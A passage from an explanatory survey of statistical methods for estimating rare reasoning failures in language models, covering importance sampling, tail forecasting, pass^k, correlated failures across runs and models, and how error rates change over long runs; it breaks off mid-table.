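| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, popcorn | 4 | 5.54% | 1.12-fold |
| | 8 | 3.37% | none |
| | 16 | 2.59% | none |

The 156-fold saving is an exception. Kim and colleagues report 52 combinations of model, template and number of votes at this setting. The median saving was just under threefold, and only six combinations had savings of more than tenfold. On the popcorn question, Gemini's failures were spread over many values, so there was little pattern for the search to use.

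Savings usually grew with the number of votes because voting removes many random failures. The questions that still fail are mostly ones that the model gets wrong more often than not, and these share particular values. One question asks for the combined length of 11 remoras, each 348 inches long, as a percentage of the length of a 1,276-foot dolphin. Qwen correctly answered 25% in two of five runs. In others it miscalculated the ratio in feet, 319/1276, as 0.2475 or 0.247. With one answer per question, such slips can occur on many inputs, and Kim and colleagues warn that their method may be less effective there. The method may therefore be less useful to an evaluator who wants the failure rate for users who ask only once.

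The more precise estimates showed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On the fish template with 16 votes, all three models answered more than 99.9% of questions correctly. Qwen failed on 0.0614% of questions, Gemini on 0.0328% and gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort on 0.0254%. The highest rate is 2.4 times the lowest, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. But the ranking depends on the template. On one about placing objects on trays, also with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.16% of questions and Qwen did not fail on any.

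These results may not apply to today's leading models. All three models are relatively small, and every question came from a template with a short list of possible values. Real questions have no such list, so an evaluator would first have to find a way to describe them by a few features that the search can adjust.

The experiments also drew repeatedly from stored results instead of running the models afresh each time. Kim and colleagues checked the confidence intervals against the average of a billion resampled draws from the ordinary distribution. This confirms that the method can recover the failure rate of the stored results, which may differ slightly from the model's true rate. Reusing stored results matters more where there were no failures. For those cases they give an upper bound of 0.00053%, which is the bound that a million independent runs without a failure would support. With 100,000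 stored results and no failures, the bound is ten times higher, at 0.0053%.

Kim and colleagues left out nine of the 27 pairs of model and template because the model did not fail in 100,000 runs. The lowest rate they estimated from actual failures was 0.017%, 17 times the failure rate of a five-nines system, so the method is untested at the reliability in the study's title. The search also needs some failures to start from. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten rounds of 1,000 questions would have only about a 10% chance of producing any.

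### Failures that the test never reaches

Importance sampling can give a precise estimate that is much too low. Suppose 1 question in 100,000 belongs to a region where the model always fails, and the search never found that region. If the learned Q assigns the region zero probability, the estimate will omit these failures however many tests the evaluator runs. The confidence interval won't account for them either, because it depends only on the variation among the test results.

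Defensive mixing makes the estimate correct on average, but any single estimate can still be far off. With λ at 0.1 and 100,000 tests, questions from the missing region come up 0.1 times on average. About nine evaluators in ten would see none of them and would underestimate the failure rate. The tenth would probably see one failure with a weight of 10, which adds 1 in 10,000 to the estimate, ten times the region's true contribution. Importance sampling is also worse than ordinary sampling at finding failures that the search has not learned about. With the same number of tests, ordinary sampling would have a 63% chance of finding this region, compared with about 10% for importance sampling.

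*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the same problem under-coverage. When the test distribution gives too little probability to some failures, their weights can become extremely large. The estimate may then vary wildly or collapse, even though the test produces more failures than before. At the lowest rates, a search over inputs may find no failures at all. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and reports that importance sampling over inputs often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs.

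A larger λ offers some protection. With λ at 0.5, about half of the tests are ordinary random ones, and the evaluator can analyse them separately. If 50,000 ordinary tests have no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.006%, whatever the search missed. This protection reduced Kim and colleagues' largest saving from 156-fold to 83-fold, but most of the smaller savings changed much less.

### Approaching a failure in stages

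Another way to estimate a very small probability is to write it as a product of larger ones. If 1 prompt in 10 produces a long response, and 1 in 10 of those prompts produces a very long response, then 1 prompt in 100 produces a very long one. Each larger probability is much easier to measure than the small one.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive responses. The program first tests a batch of random prompts and keeps a fixed share with the most extreme results, such as the top tenth. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, accepting a change only if the result is still at least as extreme as the cutoff. It keeps the top tenth of this new batch and repeats the process until it reaches the target. If three stages each keep a tenth,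 and 20 of 100 prompts in the last batch reach the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 evaluations per estimate. Their method uses only the models' responses, so it works on commercial models whose internals are hidden. However, the prompts were strings of tokens that a program generated from random numbers, and the estimates changed substantially depending on which model's vocabulary the program used. They therefore present the results as a common basis for comparing models, not as failure rates in real use.

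The staged method needs a measure of how close each result is to a failure. Response length is such a measure, whereas marking an answer only right or wrong doesn't show how close it was. For reasoning questions, an evaluator could count the wrong answers in 16 runs, looking first for questions with two wrong answers, then four, then eight. This would work only if small changes to a question led gradually towards failure. That may not be true of the juggling error, because gpt-oss-20b failed repeatedly on 84 × 2/7 but rarely on other fractions.

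Liu and colleagues apply a related idea within a single response. They sample from the original model and periodically shift sampling towards partial responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. They choose these using signals from inside the model, so they don't need to learn a test distribution. To use the method for reasoning errors, an evaluator would need access to the model's internals and a signal that appears before the error is complete.

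### Rare failures on a single question

A failure can also be rare even when the question is fixed, because the model's answers vary. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to measure such failures. It studies harmful outputs, not reasoning errors, but the statistics apply to any output that an evaluator can score as a failure.

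Researchers sampled responses from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, and weighted each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. They tuned the copy with a version of the cross-entropy method. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary runs per query with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

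As in the five-nines study, the comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. An ordinary estimate of 1 in 1,000 from 10,000 runs is based on only ten failures, and its 95% interval is about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues excluded queries with no failures in 10,000 runs, because an ordinary estimate of zero gives nothing to compare against. Some of their estimates for individual queries are far smaller, down to 5 in a trillion, and no feasible number of ordinary runs could confirm them.

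They tested only models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, but they explain how to extend the method to models that have one. The evaluator would weight the reasoning and the answer together but score only the answer. A long chain of reasoning could make the weights unstable, because each weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the original model gave each token a probability just 1% higher than the copy did, the weight after 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000. Angell and colleagues limit this instability in short responses by using the altered copy only for the first tokens and the original model for the rest. That would help with reasoning errors only if the first tokens strongly affected whether the model later made a mistake.

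### The worst question among many

To forecast whether a million questions include one that the model would get wrong half the time, an evaluator has to know how the failure probability varies from question to question, not just its average.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast the most failure-prone queries in a large set from a much smaller one. They also studied harmful outputs. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output, then converted it to a score:

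s = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p but has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate than a probability, which cannot exceed 1. The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that shrinks exponentially. If the scores have this kind of tail, the highest ones follow a straight line:

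ln(share of queries with a score above s) = a × s + b

The slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues fitted a and b to only the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share equal to 1/n and solved for s. They called this the Gumbel-tail method.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is 1.5. The forecast failure probability is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. A model can therefore look safe on every query in a small test but fail fairly often on a query in a larger set.

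Jones and colleagues mostly fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. They forecast three quantities and compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors in the table are the factors by which forecasts were typically off, calculated from the average error on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, Gumbel-tail method | Typical error, bell curve |
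|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of queries with a failure probability above a threshold | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure when each query runs once | 19-fold | 330-fold |

The third forecast extrapolated from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000. The bell curve did so badly on the second quantity because most of its data come from ordinary queries, which provide little information about the extremes.

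Even the better method leaves wide uncertainty about the worst query. If it forecasts a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, a typical error in either direction would put the true value at 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 20. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. Larger tests helped, as expected for a line fitted to only ten points, and the share rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the worst query's failure probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so its errors tend to be cautious. It does not provide a confidence interval.

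Jones and colleagues could measure tiny probabilities in most of these experiments because they chose a specific output in advance and read its probability directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, they instead estimated each probability from 100 or 500 sampled responses. Their forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, but the failure probabilities in this experiment were much larger, which leaves less room for a forecast to be wrong by a large factor.

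Angell and colleagues forecast the worst case without assuming any shape for the tail. Let F(t) be the share of test queries whose failure probability is at most t. If future queries are independent draws from the same mix, the chance that at least one of n queries has a failure probability above t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ

For example, if 1 test query in 1,000 has a failure probability above 10%, there is a 63% chance that 1,000 new queries will include at least one like it. To check the formula, they made 25 rewrites of each of 309 queries, measured the failure probabilities on a random 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries, and predicted the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were close to the results. This test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, because the predicted group was only about twice as large as the measured one and a random split would usually put rewrites of the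 same query in both.

This simpler method cannot forecast a failure probability higher than the highest in the test. If no test query has a failure probability above t, then F(t) is 1 and the formula gives zero chance that any later query will exceed t, however many there are. The Gumbel-tail method can forecast higher failure probabilities, but only by assuming that the line continues beyond the test data.

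### Whether these forecasts would hold for reasoning errors

Neither study tested arithmetic or multi-step reasoning. The forecasts would carry over only if the failure probabilities of reasoning questions rose smoothly towards the worst ones, so that moderately difficult questions could help predict the extremes. Systematic failures could break this pattern. Suppose a model has a failure probability below 0.1% on nearly every question but always fails on 1 question in 10,000. A test of 1,000 questions would have about a 90% chance of including none of the questions it always fails. In that case, the ten highest scores would all come from ordinary questions, and the forecast could badly underestimate the worst case.

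The evaluator would also have to measure very small failure probabilities on individual questions. With a hundred sampled answers, the evaluator cannot distinguish a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, because both will usually produce no failures. The evaluator can read the probability of a short, fixed answer directly from the model, but a thinking model can reach the same wrong answer through an enormous number of chains of reasoning, and the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. Importance sampling on each question might make the measurement practical if the importance weights stayed stable.

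Finally, both forecasts assume that future questions come from the same mix as the test questions, so they can't support claims about harder ones. Even rewording may matter, since Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites of a query could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. A test set with only one wording of each question could therefore miss much of the variation that users would produce.

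With templates like those of Kim and colleagues, an evaluator could measure failure probabilities on 1,000 generated questions, forecast the highest failure probability among 100,000, and then run the larger set to check the forecast. Systematic failures such as the one on 2/7 would be the hardest part of the test.

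## Whether failures are independent across runs, questions and models

Repeated runs can separate random failures from systematic ones. Suppose two systems both fail 1% of the time, but System A fails at random and System B always fails on the same 1% of questions. If we pick a question at random and run it twice, both runs fail 0.01% of the time with System A and 1% of the time with System B. If we run it three times and use a majority vote, which fails when at least two runs fail, System A's failure rate drops to about 0.03%, while System B's stays at 1%. A test that runs each question once can't distinguish the two systems, because both produce about ten failures per thousand questions.

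### Success on every run

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, for customer-service agents that have to handle the same request correctly every time. System A succeeds on each run independently with probability 99%, so its pass^5 is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. System B has a pass^5 of 99% because it succeeds on the same 99% of questions every time. A system with a high pass^k can therefore still fail some questions however many times they are rerun.

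To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and calculates

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The result is the share of all groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 5, it is 8,568/15,504, or 55%. The evaluator then averages over tasks.

Using (c/n)ᵏ instead gives 59% in this example. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that this shortcut is too high on average, because a lucky success rate raises the estimate by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests agents on 507 business tasks with 20 runs each. The shortcut gives GPT-5.2 a pass^20 of 11.75%, but the model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, so the unbiased estimate is 8.7%. The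 shortcut gives a task a score of 36% even when one of its 20 runs failed.

If a model succeeds in all 20 runs of a task, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that task is still about 14%.

If all tasks were equally hard and runs were independent, pass^k would equal the average success rate raised to the power k. In practice it is usually far higher. Yao and colleagues found that gpt-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks in a single run and had a pass^8 of about 25%, compared with 2% under those assumptions. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), tasks passed in 19.3% of single runs and passed all five runs in 13.8% of five-run sequences, compared with 0.03% under the same assumptions. But only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time. Real agents thus fall between System A and System B.

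Models differ in how their failures are spread across tasks. In the business tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of single runs and had a pass^20 of 47% by the shortcut, so about four fifths of its successes were on tasks it solved nearly every time. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs, but its pass^20 was only 18%. Retrying a failed Kimi-K3 run would often work, if the user could recognise the failure.

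### Measuring the correlation

The correlation ρ between two runs of the same question, which determines the design effect, also describes how far a system is from A or B. Let θ be the failure probability of a particular question, and p the average of θ over all questions. Then

ρ = variance of θ / (p × (1 − p))

The chance that two runs of the same question both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the chance that a second run fails when the first has failed:

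repeat rate = p + ρ × (1 − p)

When failures are rare, p is close to zero, so the repeat rate is close to ρ. A correlation of 0.4 then means that about 40% of failures would happen again on a rerun.

To calculate failure probabilities over more than two runs, we need to know how θ is distributed across questions. The beta-binomial model assumes that each question's θ comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, and that runs of the same question are independent given its θ. The beta distribution's two parameters are p(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The table applies the model to an average failure rate p of 1%.

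| Correlation ρ | Two runs both fail | Majority of three fails | All five runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (System A) | 0.01% | 0.03% | 95.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.29% | 95.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 0.84% | 97.7% |
| 1 (System B) | 1% | 1% | 99% |

A correlation of 0.1 makes the majority vote wrong almost ten times as often as it would be if failures were independent. The vote's error rate also depends on how failure rates are distributed across questions. If 2% of questions fail about half the time and the rest never fail, p and ρ are the same as in the third row, but the majority of three is wrong about 1% of the time, which is no better than a single run.

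*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimated ρ from logs of two Llama-3 models attempting each mathematics problem 10,000 times. The values ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. The lowest came from the 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, where it failed in about 7% of runs. By the formula above, about 45% of those failures would have recurred on a rerun. These models are old and their failure rates are far above one in a thousand, so the figures show only that strong correlation is common.

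In separate data from a smaller Llama model, Bay and Yearick checked whether a problem's success rate changed between five sessions of 256 runs each. It barely did, and the correlation due to such changes was about 0.0007. Runs of one problem therefore behaved like independent draws at that problem's own success rate, and nearly all the correlation came from differences between problems. Two runs of a randomly chosen problem are correlated because they share its difficulty, but they can be independent once the problem is fixed.

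Ignoring this correlation can badly distort an estimate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compares ways of estimating error rates when a language model judges the same items repeatedly. On one benchmark, treating the judgements as independent gave intervals about twelve times narrower than the beta-binomial model's. It also underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, while the beta-binomial model underestimated it in 26.

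### Unanimous runs in METR's data

METR's public results contain repeated runs of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, counted how often all the runs of one AI model on one task had the same result. A standard time-horizon calculation, which treats runs as independent, predicts that all the runs would agree for about 60% of model-task pairs, but they agreed for 83%.

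The prediction depends only on which AI model made the attempt and how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose two tasks each take an hour, and the model always solves one and never solves the other. The predicted chance of success may be 50% for both, which would mean that six runs of either task all have the same result only about 3% of the time. In fact they always do, because the model's chance of success differs between the two tasks.

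The excess unanimity is therefore evidence that human working time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular AI model, but it does not show that one run influences another. Nguyen and Fithian assume that runs are independent once the AI model and the task are fixed. Their improved calculation gives each task its own difficulty and uses a beta-binomial term to account for the remaining mismatch between particular models and particular tasks. The same repeated runs can help to separate differences between tasks from a hazard that changes with task length.

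Unanimity across runs is a poor test of independence when failures are rare. If a model fails at random in 1% of runs, 94% of sets of six runs will be unanimous successes, and if it always fails on the same 1% of questions and never on the others, every set will be unanimous. Nearly all the useful information is in the few sets that contain a failure.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied the same distinction under different names in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which Anthropic supported. They split a model's error into bias, which is the same on every run, and variance, which changes between runs. They wanted to know whether failures of advanced AI would look like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or like accidents.

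The split between bias and variance is easiest to see when each run is scored 0 if right and 1 if wrong. If a question fails in a share θ of runs, its average error is θ, which is the sum of its squared bias, θ², and its variance, θ(1 − θ). Error incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. A question that fails in 10% of runs has an incoherence of 90%, and one that always fails has an incoherence of zero. Under this scoring, incoherence equals one minus the repeat rate, so it is 99% for System A and zero for System B. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic measure of error that accounts for the whole range of answers, and they report similar patterns with other measures.

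Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 runs per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which they describe as the leading reasoning models of summer 2025. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. When they sorted questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, longer reasoning was associated with more incoherent errors in every setting. But models also reason longer on harder questions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

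A second comparison removes differences between questions by splitting each question's runs at the median amount of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but errors in the longer runs were much more incoherent. This does not prove that long reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may write more in a run because its reasoning is already confused. Asking models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4.

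In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, which are the better guide to rare errors, the larger models' remaining errors were more systematic, and so more likely to recur. Errors on the hardest questions became more random with size, although this trend was noisy.

On the science and general-knowledge questions, each run used a different random set of worked examples in the prompt. If a particular example always caused a failure, the method would count that failure as variance, even though it would recur whenever someone used the same prompt. The measured variance is therefore an upper limit on what sampling alone contributes.

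Critics mostly object to what the authors infer from the measure. RobertM points out in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large either kind of error is. If systematic failures fell from 1% to 0.01% of runs and random ones from 1% to 0.5%, incoherence would rise from 50% to 98%, although the model would have become more reliable in both respects. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replied that having a model with little bias does seem much better, and that measured trends predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do.

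*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion, focusing on how questions were sorted by reasoning length. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that incoherence combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies. Researchers studying rare errors can easily address RobertM's objection by reporting the systematic and random failure rates separately instead of their ratio.

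### Failures that recur across questions

A failure can be random on each question and still follow a pattern across questions. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rounding error on the bus question also appeared on similar problems. An evaluator who reran only the bus question would not discover that the error affects a whole type of problem.

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) shows such a pattern in agents doing multi-stage data analysis. The benchmark groups tasks by the decision they require, and each agent attempted every task three times. On "divert" tasks, pass^3 was zero for 11 of 13 agents and at most 11% for the other two. On "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three attempts or on none, while GLM-5.3-Flash was inconsistent across attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, and GLM-5.3-Flash was the reverse. A single correlation for the whole benchmark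 would hide these differences.

Related tasks provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks, because an AI model that struggles with one tends to struggle with the others. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian include a shared effect for each family to account for this correlation. The design effect applies here too, with the family as the cluster.

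### Errors shared between models

In the 1980s, engineers studying ordinary software asked whether versions of a program written by separate teams would fail on different inputs, so that a vote could correct the failures. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions from one specification and ran each version on a million random inputs. Each version was reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

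Even when programmers work separately, their programs will tend to fail on the same inputs if some inputs are hard for everyone, just as two runs of a model on a hard question tend to fail together. Different language models have further reasons to share errors, since developers train them on overlapping text and with similar methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had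 different designs.

Some of this agreement may come from the test. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two models could often choose the same one without sharing any other flaw. Errors in the answer key also create agreement, because models that all give the right answer are all marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions on a large benchmark that all 37 models tested got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and six of those seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. On most of the 160, however, the key was right. Key errors make up a larger share of the apparent errors of accurate models, so they might partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy.

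Agreement between wrong answers also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines the two in one measure. Each model answers each question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. The measure is the share of pairs, among those with at least one wrong answer, in which both answers are wrong in the same way. Two models that each failed independently on 1% of runs would score at most about 0.5%, and two that always made identical errors would score 100%.

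Shared errors weaken any system that uses one model to check another. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement on nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the design effect, the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because shared errors counted as correct. It also understated the accuracy of better models, whose correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong. An evaluator who counts rare failures this way will miss the failures that both models share.

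### Testing independence when failures are rare

The usual estimates of ρ compare results within and between questions, and they work badly when nearly every question has a perfect record. Bay and Yearick warn that the result can then be too small or even negative. It is more efficient to concentrate on the failures:

1. Run many different questions once each, drawn from the operational profile, and record the failures.
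2. Check the answer key by hand for every failed question, since a wrong key looks exactly like a systematic failure.
3. Rerun each failed question ten times with the same input and settings, and make sure that the provider is not returning stored answers.
4. Leave out the original runs and calculate the share of reruns that fail. This estimates the repeat rate.
5. Write new questions that resemble the recurring failures, to see whether a whole type of question is affected.
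6. Give the failed questions to a second model and compare its failure rate on them with its usual rate.

The fourth step is not biased by choosing questions because they failed. Questions that fail more often are more likely to enter the sample, and the repeat rate weights questions in the same way. If failures are independent and all questions have the same failure rate, the reruns should fail no more often than the first runs did.

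The power of the test (its chance of detecting a real departure from independence) depends mainly on the number of failed questions, not the number of reruns. Suppose that a tenth of failures come from questions that always fail, and the rest are random. With ten failed questions, there is a 35% chance that none is the kind that always fails, in which case rerunning each a thousand times would not help. The table gives the number of failed questions needed for a 95% chance of including at least one that always fails, and the average number of first runs needed to find that many failed questions.

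| Share of failures that are systematic | Failed questions needed | First runs at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | First runs at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5,000 | 500,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 29,000 | 2.9 million |
| 1% | 299 | 299,000 | 29.9 million |

Running every question twice to look for double failures would take about twice as many runs. Importance sampling could find failures sooner, but the evaluator would then have to weight each failed question when calculating the repeat rate.

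Ten reruns are enough to recognise a question that fails systematically, once it is in the sample. If failures were random at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that any of 29 questions would fail twice or more in ten reruns would be only about 0.1%. Questions with intermediate failure rates are easier to miss. A question that fails in half of its runs will almost certainly fail at least twice in ten, but one that fails in 10% of runs will do so only about a quarter of the time.

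If none of the 29 questions fails again, questions that always fail probably account for less than about 10% of failures. That may still be too many for a system that relies on voting. If the overall failure rate were 1 in 1,000 and 10% of failures came from questions that always fail, at least 1 answer in 10,000 would be wrong however many votes the system took. If failures were fully independent, a majority vote of three would reduce the rate to about 3 in a million.

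## How the error rate changes during a long run

An evaluator has to score every step of a long run to find out whether the error rate stays constant, because the final result shows that something went wrong but not when.

### A task that needs no planning

A model can fail a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked a fact, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed their running-total task to measure only the third kind of failure. The prompt gives the value of every word and each turn gives the next word, so the model doesn't need outside knowledge or a plan of its own.

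Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families were tested with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, and accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add a given number to a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up that number.

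### Errors in the history

As a run gets longer, the model has more text to read, including more of its own mistakes. To separate the effect of length from the effect of mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at a fixed later turn. The histories were equally long, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors in them.

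Both the length of the run and earlier errors lowered accuracy. Even when every earlier answer was correct, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. The proposed explanation is that models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of mistakes, another mistake is likely.

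These extra errors are new mistakes, since a step counts as correct if the model adds correctly to a wrong total. Removing old turns from the prompt helped considerably on this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. It would fail on a task where later steps depend on details from much earlier.

More realistic tasks provide weaker evidence of the same effect. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this pattern appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These runs weren't compared with runs whose history had been corrected, so we can't tell whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

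Agents can also reuse a faulty result without making any new mistake. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that make an early error, such as leaving a filter out of a database query, and then build on the result as if it were correct. They tend to patch later work instead of checking the original assumption.

### A rising error rate with a constant hazard

Self-conditioning cannot reduce the chance of a flawless run, because it has no effect on the error rate until the history contains an error for the model to imitate.

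Suppose a model has a 1% chance of error per turn until its first mistake, and a 5% chance per turn after that. By turn 100, about 63% of runs already contain a mistake, so the average error rate is about 3.5%. A plot of accuracy by turn would show the error rate more than tripling, even though the chance of a first mistake stays at 1% per turn. The chance of 100 correct turns is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, but multiplying the average accuracies at each turn would give only 8%.

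To predict how often a model completes a run without any error, an evaluator needs its accuracy after a clean history. The closest measurement comes from the error-free histories in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy still fell with length. This suggests that the hazard itself rises on this task. Self-conditioning matters more when a run can tolerate some errors, for example when a model processes 1,000 separate invoices and each wrong one does separate harm.

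### Thinking models

With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models showed little self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, the models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. Second, the software keeps only the answers from earlier turns, not the reasoning, so each turn starts with fresh reasoning. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to previous turns.

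Simply asking a model to write out its steps did not have the same benefit. Gemma3 models still made more errors when their history contained flawed worked steps. But they were trained differently from the Qwen3 models and also had old reasoning in their history, so this comparison can't show which difference matters.

### Three error rates in one task

Even a simple step can have several parts, and their error rates need not change together. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with thinking switched off. Each record had a short code and two numbers. The model had to write how many records it had received so far, copy the code and add the two numbers. If the code had already appeared, it had to report a duplicate instead of giving the code and the sum. Some codes reappeared after 5, 40, 150 or 300 steps.

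Serval scored three components separately in 20 runs, each with different records:

- **Duplicate recognition.** The hazard rose from 0.0019 per step in the first 200 steps to 0.011 afterwards.
- **Local processing (the code and the sum).** The hazard stayed between 0.0037 and 0.0049 in every part of the run.
- **The counter.** The model made no errors in 8,000 steps.

A repeat of all 20 runs on a second machine gave nearly the same results for duplicates and the counter.

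The absence of counter errors in 8,000 steps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the steps come from only 20 runs. If all the steps were independent, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.04% per step. Counting runs instead, the 95% upper bound is a counter error in 14% of runs of this length.

Duplicate errors rose partly because the task became harder. Among codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half of the run and 4 of 100 in the second, so it did not get worse at recognising recent codes. But the second half also included codes repeated after 150 steps, and the model missed 20 of those 80. It also mistook more new codes for duplicates, with 1 error in 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 in 3,740 after it, when there were many more old codes to confuse with a new one.

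Earlier errors do not seem to explain the whole rise. When Serval counted duplicate errors only in runs with no earlier errors of any kind, the rate still rose from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. But five errors are too few for a precise estimate.

The combined hazard for duplicates and local processing is roughly 0.6% per step before step 200 and 1.5% after it. Nearly all of the measured increase came from duplicates, but an evaluator who saw only the total might conclude that the model makes more errors of every kind in long runs. A user whose records never repeat would avoid the missed duplicates, though not the false reports.

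### Text that broke the counter

Serval then inserted a block of text before each record. One version contained irrelevant prose and made-up codes. Another listed the codes the model had already seen, which should help it recognise duplicates. The table gives the results from the second machine.

| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Local processing errors per step | Hazard of a duplicate error |
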